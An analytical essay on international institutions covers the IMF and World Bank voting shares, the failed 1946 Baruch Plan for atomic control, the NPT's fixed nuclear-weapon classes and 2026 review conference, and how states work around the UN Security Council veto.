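The IMF and World Bank make a good test of Lipscy's theory because they have nearly the same members and similar rules. His *Explaining Institutional Change* reports that bargaining over votes nonetheless went very differently in each, as the theory predicts. The theory also helps explain why the IMF survived the end of pegged exchange rates. After 1973, governments in financial trouble had no comparable lender to turn to, and creditor governments had no better way to share the cost and blame of a rescue.

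China is a harder case for Lipscy's theory. It now has about 6 per cent of the votes in each body, so its share is not noticeably larger at the Bank, which faces more competition. The Bank's reviews also stalled just as China was gaining alternatives, including the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it co-founded. Lipscy could reply that these alternatives gave China less reason to fight for votes at the Bank. But then outside options could either speed up reform or make members lose interest in it, and the theory would need a way to predict which.

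Japan had regular occasions to bargain at the World Bank, because the Bank asks rich members for new donations to its fund for the poorest countries every few years. The IMF raises quotas much less often. That difference may come from the kind of work each institution does, as Lipscy's theory would suggest, or just from how each one raises money. With only two institutions to compare, it is hard to separate the explanations.

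Competition also explains changes in members' shares better than it explains the American veto, which has lasted in both the Bank and the IMF. The amendment rules explain the veto better, because neither body can remove it without American consent.

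## Why was no lasting institution founded to control atomic energy in 1946?

Delegates finished the Bretton Woods agreements and the UN Charter before the public knew that anyone was building an atomic bomb. They signed the Charter in June 1945, three weeks before the first nuclear test. A year later the United States, still the only country with the bomb, proposed a world authority that would own or manage every plant capable of making one. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal, and the UN commission that debated it stopped work in 1949 without an agreement.

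### A charter from before the bomb

Hardly anyone at the San Francisco conference knew about the bomb, but President Truman had learned of it when he took office that April. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams (2020), Henry Stimson, his secretary of war, advised him to postpone the conference until they could think through what the bomb would mean. Truman went ahead, and at the signing he said that changing world conditions would require readjustments to the Charter. The article interprets this as a veiled reference to the bomb. It may have been, but Truman could have said the same of any new treaty.

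On 10 October 1945, two weeks before the UN Charter came into force, the New York Times published a letter that called the Charter "a tragic illusion". The signatories included Albert Einstein, Supreme Court Justice Owen Roberts and Senator J. William Fulbright, and Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction* adds the novelist Thomas Mann. They objected that the Charter left rival states fully sovereign, and they wanted a federal constitution for the world. Fulbright was not hostile to the UN, and in 1943, as a member of the House of Representatives, he had given his name to a resolution in favour of an international body to keep the peace.

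The letter relied on an old argument for world government, which the bomb made more urgent. Einstein told an interviewer that November that atomic energy had not created a new problem. John Foster Dulles, then secretary of state, made a narrower criticism in 1953. He had advised the American delegation at San Francisco, and he now called the Charter "obsolete before it actually came into force". If the delegates had known of the bomb, he said, they would have written much stronger provisions on disarmament. This is doubtful, because by 1946 every government knew of the bomb and the great powers still could not agree on such provisions.

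### The American plan

A few insiders had thought about international control during the war. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) gives the fullest account of their proposals. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin negotiations. Bohr left thinking he had made an impression, but Roosevelt mainly wondered whether Bohr was a security risk. That September the senior science officials Vannevar Bush and James Conant warned Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years.

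In December 1945 the Soviet Union agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly created it the following month in its first resolution. The Commission had twelve members, the eleven then on the Security Council plus Canada. At Soviet insistence it reported to the Council rather than the Assembly, because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Council.

To develop a US proposal, Dean Acheson of the State Department chaired a committee with David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. They relied on consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The consultants concluded that inspection alone would not work, because a reactor that generates power also produces plutonium, and inspectors would have to guess what a government meant to do with it. They proposed instead that an Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run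 every plant that could serve a weapons programme. Any national plant of that kind would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no state would gain a decisive advantage if the arrangement collapsed. It would do its own weapons research, because the consultants thought a body without leading expertise would not recognise new dangers. Governments could run power stations on fuel that the authority had "denatured", meaning mixed with another isotope to make it useless in a bomb.

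Two of the plan's technical assumptions were wrong. Denaturing did not work as hoped, and the consultants admitted that a skilled state might reverse it. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) explains that uranium also proved much more common than people had thought, which by the 1950s made it impractical to control every mine. The plan also did not specify when the United States would stop making bombs, or whether it would destroy its existing ones or hand them to the UN.

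Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and made several changes. He presented his version to the Commission on 14 June 1946, and the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a rival plan five days later.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report, March 1946 | Baruch Plan, June 1946 | Gromyko Plan, June 1946 |
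|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls materials and plants | The authority owns all mines and runs all dangerous plants. | The authority owns or manages dangerous plants. Private firms can mine and refine under its inspection. | States keep their own. Two UN committees exchange information and monitor compliance. |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | At the end, with no date | At the end, once controls are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
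| How violators are punished | It relies on openness and early warning. | Swift penalties, possibly including atomic attack, with no veto | Each state punishes violators under its own law, and the Security Council veto remains. |

Baruch also wanted the process to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". The United States would have learned what the Soviet Union had before giving up much itself, and could then have abandoned the process with little loss.

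### The Soviet reply and the vote

Gromyko wanted to reverse the order in Baruch's plan, so that states would ban and destroy atomic weapons before discussing how to check compliance. He later said the Soviet Union could not accept Baruch's proposals even in part, according to the US Energy Department's history, OSTI's *international control*.

Neither side seems to have expected the other to agree. In a telegram that June, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow called Gromyko's plan disingenuous and said it obscured the basic issue of inspection. He recommended that Washington recapture the "moral ascendancy" by offering to discuss the control of all weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that American leaders had given up hope of an agreement by mid-1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda purposes, and that Soviet leaders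 were doing much the same.

On 30 December 1946 the Commission adopted a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Accounts of the vote often contain errors. Van der Merwe and Hadshar attribute the plan's failure to a Soviet veto. Zaidi and Dafoe place the vote in the Security Council, which had only eleven members, although twelve states voted or abstained. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* dates the vote to 31 December, perhaps because the report was due at the Council that day, according to *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (1946).

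The abstention was enough to end the plan's chances, because the Commission could only make recommendations and no treaty could bind the Soviet Union without its consent. The Soviet veto came only in June 1948, against an American draft resolution in the Council endorsing the plan. The Commission suspended its work in 1949 and the Assembly dissolved it in 1952, which is probably why Summerscales dates its end to 1949 and Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) to 1952.

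### Whose fault was it?

American officials at the time blamed the Soviet refusal of inspection. Stalin did oppose foreign inspectors, for military as well as political reasons. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown American bombers where the Soviet plants were. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a trade-off between transparency and security, and they doubt that any scheme could have satisfied both governments.

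Critics of the American terms also had a good case. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, compared the negotiations to a card game in which the Soviet Union held two cards, American ignorance of its uranium supplies and scientific progress. Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the United States should go on making bombs through most of the process.

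The dispute over the veto probably mattered less than Baruch thought. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the only serious penalty would be war, and governments could go to war whether or not the Security Council had voted. But Baruch had told the American public that the issue was vital, which left him little room to compromise. The Soviet Union had reason to distrust the UN, where the United States could count on most of the votes. A physicist who advised the Soviet delegation expected any control body to be American in practice.

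Distrust was growing for other reasons. The American and Soviet governments were already quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, and news of a Soviet atomic spy ring broke in February 1946. Historians disagree about how much the spying affected American policy.

The Soviet bomb project is the strongest reason to doubt that better American terms would have succeeded. Stalin gave the project his full support after Hiroshima, and Soviet physicists started their first reactor on 25 December 1946, five days before the Commission voted. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Documents from Stalin's files also support this doubt. Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* concludes that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement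 possible or desirable. But most of these documents date from the last three months of 1946, according to Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, so they are weaker evidence of what Stalin would have thought of the milder American proposal in March, which Summerscales says interested Soviet officials a little.

The United States may not have accepted a deal either. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, told officials that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb, and many of them saw no urgency. Baruch and his team were willing to go without an agreement rather than make a real concession. Oppenheimer blamed Soviet non-cooperation for most of the failure, but he also complained that Washington had never approached Moscow directly at the highest level. Direct talks might have shown sooner that no deal was possible, but they seem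 unlikely to have persuaded Stalin to stop his bomb program.

### Do Zaidi and Dafoe's lessons hold up?

Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine lessons for controlling powerful technologies, including AI. The most encouraging is that radical proposals can become official policy when a technology is alarming enough and normal politics seems to have failed. The American plan supports this, since it became policy within a year of Hiroshima. But some of the historians they cite doubt that Baruch was sincere, and one describes the view that he designed his plan as propaganda. So a government may adopt a radical plan because it expects the other side to reject it.

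They also say that hard-headed supporters of national power can be crucial but unreliable allies, and Truman and Baruch fit that description. The warning about secrecy is also well supported. An American war plan from January 1946 assumed that the air force had 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven. Secrecy also helped Groves, because few people could check his estimate of Soviet progress. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, less than four years after he began giving that estimate.

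Zaidi and Dafoe suggest, less convincingly, that officials near retirement are good candidates for enacting idealistic policies. Their examples are Stimson, who proposed an agreement with Moscow just before he retired, and James Byrnes, the secretary of state who set up Acheson's committee. They describe the committee as one of Byrnes's final acts after a demotion in December 1945, but he stayed in office until January 1947.

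Their main conclusion is that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. They think success would have required something as drastic as Stalin's death in 1945, or a Soviet Union willing to be the junior power. The evidence about Stalin supports them, but they acknowledge that this is a single case, that one large shock might have changed the outcome, and that there is much less historical work on the Soviet side. The evidence probably doesn't support a stronger claim than that success was very unlikely.

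### A monopoly without a settlement

The American monopoly lasted four years, but it gave the United States less power to dictate terms than its leaders hoped. Some Americans wanted to use it to impose an agreement. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attack on its nuclear plants. But the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948, and its planners did not know where many of the targets were. The Soviet army could probably have overrun much of Europe in response, and the American public did not want another war.

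Each great power had gained a privilege by signing the UN Charter at San Francisco, but the Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to give up its bomb project at once and the United States to give up its bombs eventually. The distribution of power was also about to change. The Soviet Union expected to have its own bomb, so it had little reason to accept rules written while it had none.

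Later bodies and rules were much narrower than the 1946 proposals. The IAEA did not own the world's nuclear materials, and governments agreed on the NPT only after five states had tested weapons: the United States in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. By 1959 the two superpowers had more than 10,000 warheads between them.

The former UN official Damodaran (2021) treats the Assembly's first resolution as a precedent for a UN agency on AI. The resolution is a good precedent for speed, since the Assembly passed it less than six months after Hiroshima, but a poor one for results. Signore Galilei suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single monopoly over a dangerous technology. The later nuclear rules support this, although governments agreed to them only when the strongest states could keep their weapons.

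## How did the Non-Proliferation Treaty turn a date into permanent legal classes?

The American plan of 1946 would eventually have left no government with atomic bombs of its own. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature 22 years later, lets five states keep theirs and commits every other member to having none. The five had each exploded a nuclear device before the treaty's cutoff of 1 January 1967, which had already passed, so no other country could join them. The treaty provided for one conference, 25 years after it took effect, to decide how long it would last, and in 1995 that conference made it permanent.

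### What each side promised

Article I bars the nuclear-weapon states from giving nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and from helping non-nuclear states to make them. The nuclear-weapon states may still help one another, so the United States could go on assisting Britain with warhead design. The non-nuclear states promise in Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons.

The wording of these two articles depended largely on West Germany. The Soviet Union wanted to rule out any German share in a jointly owned NATO nuclear force. Timerbaev (1999), a Soviet negotiator, writes in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* that American officials came to accept this in 1966 but refused any treaty that would disturb existing NATO arrangements. American bombs therefore stayed in non-nuclear allied countries, under American control.

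Article III requires non-nuclear states to accept IAEA safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection, on all their peaceful nuclear material, but places no such duty on the nuclear-weapon states. West Germany, Japan and Italy resented this and, according to an article published by the IAEA, found inspection unacceptable unless they could enjoy the same civil benefits as the nuclear powers. The standard safeguards agreement of 1971 was a compromise under which inspectors checked material that governments had declared and did not search for hidden plants. As a result, most of their effort went to Canada, West Germany and Japan, according to *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Three* (2019), a collection from VCDNP, a Vienna research centre. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme as a treaty member, and inspectors uncovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA introduced a protocol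 that gives inspectors wider access, but signing it is voluntary.

Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and the treaty does not forbid members to enrich uranium. According to *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, a National Security Archive collection of declassified records, a State Department analyst saw in 1968 that a state could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy", then withdraw and quickly build a bomb. Article V also promised non-nuclear states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. People once had high hopes of using these for mining and digging canals, but by 1995 members had concluded that they had no benefits.

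Article VI commits every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but it sets no deadline and gives no one the job of judging progress. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that states must bring such negotiations to a conclusion as well as hold them, but its opinion was advisory.

Article IX sets the cutoff date, and Article VIII makes it hard to change. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of all members, including every nuclear-weapon state and every member then on the IAEA's board (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The board has 35 seats, so more states can block an amendment to the treaty than to the UN Charter. An amendment would also bind only the members that ratified it. No one has ever amended the treaty.

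Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its "supreme interests". But a state that leaves and then tests a bomb does not become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, because it had not tested one before the cutoff date.

### When the five became the P5

The drafters of 1968 do not seem to have meant the nuclear-weapon states to match the Security Council's five permanent members, since the government in Taipei held China's seat when the treaty opened for signature. Taipei signed at once and ratified in 1970 as a non-nuclear state. Beijing had the bomb but belonged to neither the UN nor the treaty.

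France stayed out too. The country list published by the IAEA shows that it was one of 21 states that abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968, while Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against. The treaty could start without France or China because it needed ratification only by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and forty other states. Under the cutoff date, both could still join later as nuclear-weapon states.

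The five states that qualified as nuclear-weapon states under the treaty first matched the Security Council's five permanent members in October 1971, when Beijing took over the Chinese seat. China and France joined the treaty in 1992, and all five attended a treaty conference together for the first time in 1995.

### Why the treaty began with a time limit

Both superpowers wanted a treaty with no end date, and their drafts of 1965 and 1967 had none. American allies objected. The Italian delegate said that an "iron corset" around future generations might burst, as Onderco recounts in *Networked Nonproliferation*. Italy proposed fixed terms that would renew automatically, with a chance to leave at the end of each. In July 1967, American officials replied that Italy could raise changes at a review conference and propose amendments (National Security Archive, 1967). This assurance was weak because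 any nuclear-weapon state could block an amendment.

The Soviet Union rejected easy exits, and West Germany wanted a term of five to ten years. The negotiators settled on a term of 25 years, followed by a conference at which a simple majority of members would decide whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". The negotiators were uncertain about nuclear technology, and the nuclear age was barely 25 years old.

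By 1995 the allies had stopped objecting. The United States had given them conventional arms, a promise of nuclear protection and, in some cases, a part in NATO's nuclear planning. Opposition now came mostly from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries that complained that the nuclear-weapon states had not disarmed.

### How the 1995 conference made it permanent

Before the conference, some governments claimed that the treaty would expire. In *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty*, Graham used the text and the negotiating record to dispute this. Few delegates at the conference wanted the treaty to end, and the choice was between three drafts.

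Canada's proposal would extend the treaty indefinitely without conditions. Mexico's would also extend it indefinitely, but with a list of disarmament measures attached. Indonesia and ten other non-aligned states proposed 25-year periods, each followed by another unless a majority of members voted to stop. Canada needed signatures from 90 of the 178 members to show that it had a majority. *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension* (Rauf and Johnson, 1995) reports that it reached 90 on 4 May and had 103 the next day. Rauf had been on the Canadian delegation, so he was not a neutral observer, but the article openly describes the "heavy pressure" that nuclear-weapon states put on others. Canada alone had drawn up a list of 74 governments to lobby.

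The opponents were also badly organised. The non-aligned states could not agree on a position when they met at Bandung, in Indonesia, in the second week of the conference. Egypt would not back any option without progress on Israel, and Nigeria wanted one short extension. The 25-year plan emerged too late to gather support. Rauf and Johnson think it might have attracted more states if its backers had proposed it months earlier.

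The majority could have won a vote, but the conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, wanted to avoid one. He feared that a public split would weaken the treaty, as he explains in UNIDIR's *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT*. Some delegations that supported indefinite extension also wanted a secret ballot, so nobody could be quite sure of the numbers. South Africa, which supported indefinite extension, proposed a compromise that added stronger reviews and a declaration of principles for judging disarmament.

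On 11 May the conference adopted three linked decisions without a vote: the extension, the principles and the stronger reviews. Arab states also wanted the conference to address Israel, which had not joined the treaty. The United States refused to single Israel out, so the conference adopted a milder resolution, sponsored by the United States, Britain and Russia, that called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Diplomats described the package as "permanence with accountability", according to Selezneva (2025). The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, estimates that possibly a third of the members would have refused to accept the extension without the rest of the package.

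| What non-nuclear states obtained in 1995 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| A treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996 | It opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force. |
| Immediate talks on a ban on making fissile material for weapons | Governments have never agreed on a text. |
| "Systematic and progressive efforts" to cut nuclear arsenals | Russia and the United States made large cuts, but the last treaty limiting their arsenals expired in February 2026. |
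| A zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East | It does not exist. |
| Stronger reviews, with preparatory meetings between conferences | The meetings take place, but four of the six review conferences since 1995 ended without an agreed document. |

Nuclear arsenals shrank substantially. Timerbaev cites a combined American and Soviet peak of 60,000 to 80,000 warheads, and Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that nine countries had 12,241 in total in January 2025. But Washington and Moscow negotiated most of the reductions between themselves, so it is hard to credit the cuts to the promises made in 1995.

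The extension is legally binding, whereas the other decisions are only politically binding, and breaking them does not undo the extension. Nobody could therefore enforce the promises that the non-nuclear states received in return for an irreversible extension. A simple majority was enough to make the treaty permanent, but restoring a time limit would require an amendment, which any nuclear-weapon state can block. Under Indonesia's plan, a majority could have ended the treaty in 2020.

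This power may not have been worth much, because the non-nuclear states would have been threatening to end a treaty that also protects them from one another's bombs. Rauf and Johnson think most had decided for themselves that their security required indefinite extension or something close to it. Some form of extension was nearly certain in 1995, and the conference decided whether members would ever get to vote on it again.

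### How well has the freeze held?

The treaty still recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, but nine states now have nuclear weapons. Most analysts think Israel had its first by the late 1960s, though it neither confirms nor denies having any. India tested a device in 1974 and weapons in 1998, and Pakistan tested its own within weeks of the 1998 tests. None of the three ever joined the treaty. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Members have never settled whether that withdrawal was valid, which is probably why the UN counts 191 members, while *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (Wan, 2026) counts 190.

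Israel, India and Pakistan could join only by disarming first. South Africa had secretly built six bombs, but it dismantled them as apartheid was ending and joined as a non-nuclear state in 1991. The treaty was probably not the reason it disarmed, since its security had improved and its white government may not have wanted to leave the bombs to a successor. But the treaty did give South Africa a recognised way to prove it had changed course.

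Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan are better evidence that the classes matter. All three had Soviet warheads on their territory, and the Soviet Union had first tested a nuclear weapon in Kazakhstan. They might have argued that they too were heirs to a state that had tested before 1967. But other governments treated only Russia as the continuation of the Soviet Union, and the three joined the treaty as non-nuclear states by the end of 1994 and sent the warheads to Russia. Moscow had kept control of the launch codes, so they were not giving up a working arsenal. Ukraine received assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

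India is the main case in which other states relaxed the consequences of the date without changing the date itself. India had made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common rules for nuclear sales. From 1992, its members would not sell reactors or fuel to a non-nuclear state unless all its nuclear plants were under safeguards, and the principles of 1995 endorsed the same condition.

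In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus, exempted India at the request of the United States. India put its civilian reactors under safeguards, kept its military plants outside them, and repeated a pledge not to test. It could then keep its weapons and buy nuclear fuel abroad, which is much of what Article IV offers to members. Under the treaty India is still not a nuclear-weapon state. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it, and China has blocked India from joining the group itself. The exemption shows how a treaty can lose some of its effect without being amended when powerful states agree to make an exception, though this one needed the consent of all 45 members of the group.

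### The 2026 Review Conference and the attacks on Iran

Members review the treaty about every five years and adopt a final document only by consensus. They have done so at four of eleven conferences, in 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone, and Russia blocked it in 2022 over references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied.

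Iran was the main obstacle to consensus at the 2026 review conference. In June 2025, the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined in. Iran soon suspended cooperation with the agency. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two months before the conference opened. American delegates insisted that the final document say Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the drafters had removed a passage condemning the attacks, according to Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). On 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus and did not put the text forward.

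The American delegate accused Iran of holding the other members "hostage". Iran's delegate replied that two states with nuclear weapons had attacked a country without any, and that the nuclear-weapon states were violating the treaty by not disarming. The last draft would have been weak even if Iran had accepted it. United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what negotiators had cut or diluted, including criticism of arsenal expansion, a successor to the American–Russian treaty that expired in February, and the principle that indefinite extension does not mean indefinite possession. That principle was central to the 1995 bargain, and many non-nuclear states had shown their impatience with Article VI by negotiating a ban treaty in 2017.

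Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) notes that all three recent conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue, and concludes that review conferences should not focus on such issues. That would be hard, because a promise about the Middle East was part of the deal that extended the treaty. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) suggests that another issue might have broken the talks if Iran had not, since Russia and South Korea were at odds over North Korea. Russia, China and Iran also blocked an attempt to adopt only the procedural parts. Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation* (2026) found the same divisions still in place in November.

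Failure to agree on a document changes nobody's legal obligations, and the treaty survived earlier failures. The attacks on Iran may matter more. Iran had accepted inspection of its nuclear facilities, and two nuclear-armed states bombed them anyway. North Korea left the treaty and built weapons, and nobody has attacked it. A government that fears invasion could reasonably conclude that leaving is safer. It could also conclude that approaching the bomb slowly is the most dangerous course, because Iran was attacked at that stage.

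The nearest precedent is Iraq, which moved to a larger secret programme after Israel destroyed one of its safeguarded reactors in 1981. Inspectors missed that programme for years. This is only one case, but it is a reason to doubt that bombing strengthens a system that relies on inspection.

### The treaty or alliances?

President Kennedy said in 1963 that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975, unless governments acted. *Risky Business*, by NTI, an American non-profit that campaigns on nuclear risks, credits the treaty and related measures with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. Only ten states, counting South Africa, have ever built nuclear weapons, so the early forecasts were far too high. But they often counted countries that could build a bomb, and many of those may never have wanted one.

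VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Two* (2019) names countries that observers in the mid-1960s thought technically able to follow China in building nuclear weapons within ten years. They included five American allies (Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan and West Germany), two neutral states (Sweden and Switzerland), and India and Israel. Only India and Israel went on to build weapons, and neither had a formal American guarantee. This pattern favours alliances as the explanation for restraint. The treaty's long membership list is also weak evidence of its effect. Onderco notes that states facing more severe threats were less likely to sign, so the treaty may look effective partly because the states most likely to break it stayed out.

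Alliances do not fully explain which countries built bombs either. Britain and France built them while allied to the United States, and Pakistan did so despite long military ties with it. Sweden and Switzerland gave up their plans without joining an alliance, although Onderco notes that Western assurances reached some countries outside NATO, including Sweden.

Taiwan shows how inspection and dependence on an ally can work together. IAEA inspectors found discrepancies at a Taiwanese reactor in 1976, but it took American pressure, then and again in 1988, to end the weapons work. Inspection gave Washington more evidence to act on, and Taiwan could not risk refusing because it depended on the United States for its defence. Otherwise it could have ignored the inspectors, as North Korea later did.

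The treaty probably helped most by letting rivals see that the others were not building bombs, and it did little to stop a government that felt seriously threatened. The State Department analyst who warned of "nuclear pregnancy" in 1968 thought the remedy lay outside the treaty. He thought the United States would have to maintain a presence around the world so that vulnerable countries did not feel pushed into building a bomb.

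## How do states get around bodies they cannot reform?

The UN Charter, the NPT and the IMF's Articles are very hard to amend, so states have found other ways to get what these texts do not allow or what another state would veto. They have reinterpreted the rules, moved a question to an organ where no state has a veto, acted without permission, and built new bodies.

### Reinterpreting the Charter: peacekeeping

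The UN Charter does not mention peacekeeping. Chapter VI covers the peaceful settlement of disputes and Chapter VII covers sanctions and force. Lightly armed soldiers who stand between two armies with both sides' consent don't fit either chapter, so Dag Hammarskjöld, Secretary-General from 1953 to 1961, placed them in "Chapter Six and a Half". The UN sent unarmed observers to Palestine in 1948 and its first armed peacekeeping force to Egypt in 1956. When Egypt withdrew its consent in May 1967, the force had to leave, and war with Israel followed within weeks.

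The Soviet Union refused to pay for the force in Egypt, and it and France both refused to pay for a larger one in the Congo. In 1962 the International Court of Justice accepted the new reading of the Charter, advising by nine votes to five that these were ordinary UN expenses that all members must share. The two governments still did not pay. Under Article 19, a member two years in arrears loses its vote in the Assembly, but the Assembly avoided almost all formal votes in its 1964–65 session so that nobody would have to apply the rule. In 1965 the United States stopped insisting on the rule, and nobody could make the two permanent members pay for the forces.

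Peacekeeping became the UN's most visible work, with more than 100,000 uniformed personnel in the mid-2010s. But the Security Council has created almost every mission since the 1960s, so a permanent member can veto a mission's renewal. On 30 October 2026 Russia vetoed an American draft that would have extended the mission in Western Sahara for a year and named Morocco's autonomy proposal as the "only basis" for negotiations. The mission is now closing after 35 years (Gaston, *Beyond the Veto*, United Nations University), even though both countries had offered to keep it. Russia's own draft would have renewed the existing mandate.

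### Moving the question: Uniting for Peace

The General Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution on 3 November 1950 by 52 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions. The United States had proposed it because the Soviet delegate was back in the Council and could veto further action on Korea. Its legal basis is one word in Article 24, which gives the Council "primary" responsibility for peace. The sponsors argued that the Assembly must therefore have a secondary responsibility. The procedure has three steps:

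1. A permanent member's veto stops the Council from acting on a threat to peace or an act of aggression.
2. Any seven Council members (now nine) or a majority of all UN members call an emergency special session, which can meet within 24 hours. The Council's vote is procedural, so no one can veto it.
3. The Assembly recommends collective measures, which can include armed force after a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

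The Assembly can only recommend, so the procedure gets round the veto without acquiring the Council's power to bind members.

Two crises in the same week of 1956 suggest that the procedure depends on pressure from powerful states. Britain and France vetoed Security Council resolutions on their attack on Egypt, and the Soviet Union vetoed one on its invasion of Hungary. The Council referred both crises to the General Assembly, which called for a ceasefire in Egypt and a Soviet withdrawal from Hungary. British and French troops had left Egypt by late December, and the peacekeeping force took over, but Soviet troops stayed in Hungary. The outcomes probably differed mainly because of American pressure. The United States refused to support the pound and blocked British access to IMF money until Britain accepted the ceasefire, but it had no comparable leverage over the Soviet Union.

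The Assembly opened its eleventh emergency special session in February 2022, after Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine. Russia voted against calling the session, but its vote did not count as a veto. The Assembly condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5 and later suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council, which it could do because it elects the Council's members. In February 2026 an Assembly resolution on Ukraine won 107 votes, with 12 against and 51 abstentions, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. The United States abstained after failing to remove a reference to Ukraine's territorial integrity. The two resolutions had different texts, so the fall from 141 to 107 votes is only an approximate measure of the change in support.

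### Making vetoes cost an explanation: Resolution 76/262

In April 2022 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 76/262 without a vote, on a proposal from Liechtenstein. The Assembly's president must now convene a debate within ten working days of any Security Council veto, unless an emergency special session is already dealing with the same matter. No veto can stop the debate. The vetoing state may speak first but does not have to, and the Assembly does not have to adopt anything afterwards.

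On 26 October 2026 the General Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said it had held 21 debates on Security Council vetoes, according to Geo News. In the April debate, Russia's delegate defended vetoing a resolution on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, saying it would have given "carte blanche" for more attacks (News, *UN General Assembly debates Strait of Hormuz closure after China, Russia veto*, 2026). The American ambassador accused Russia and China of shielding Iran. By 1 October the Assembly was discussing another Chinese and Russian veto, over a panel of experts on sanctions against Iran (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026). It held a further debate on 10 and 11 November, after the veto on Western Sahara.

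The debates have made permanent members explain their vetoes in public, and the Council now sends the Assembly special reports on vetoes. There is little sign that the debates have made vetoes rarer or reversed any. Nobody can know how many vetoes the prospect of a debate has prevented, but Russia vetoed the Western Sahara resolution four days after Rahman said he hoped the debates would be needed less often. The debates may be most useful for prompting members to act elsewhere. Gaston thinks the Assembly could use its own powers to preserve some of the Western Sahara mission's work, and what the Assembly did in 1956 supports her view.

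### Acting without authorisation: Kosovo and Iraq

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 to stop its campaign against Kosovo's Albanian majority. The allies did not ask the UN Security Council for permission, because Russia and China had made it clear that they would refuse. On 26 March Russia proposed a resolution demanding an end to the bombing, and the Council rejected it by twelve votes to three. The bombing lasted 78 days. On 10 June the Council authorised an international force and a UN administration for Kosovo. An independent international commission later called the intervention "illegal but legitimate".

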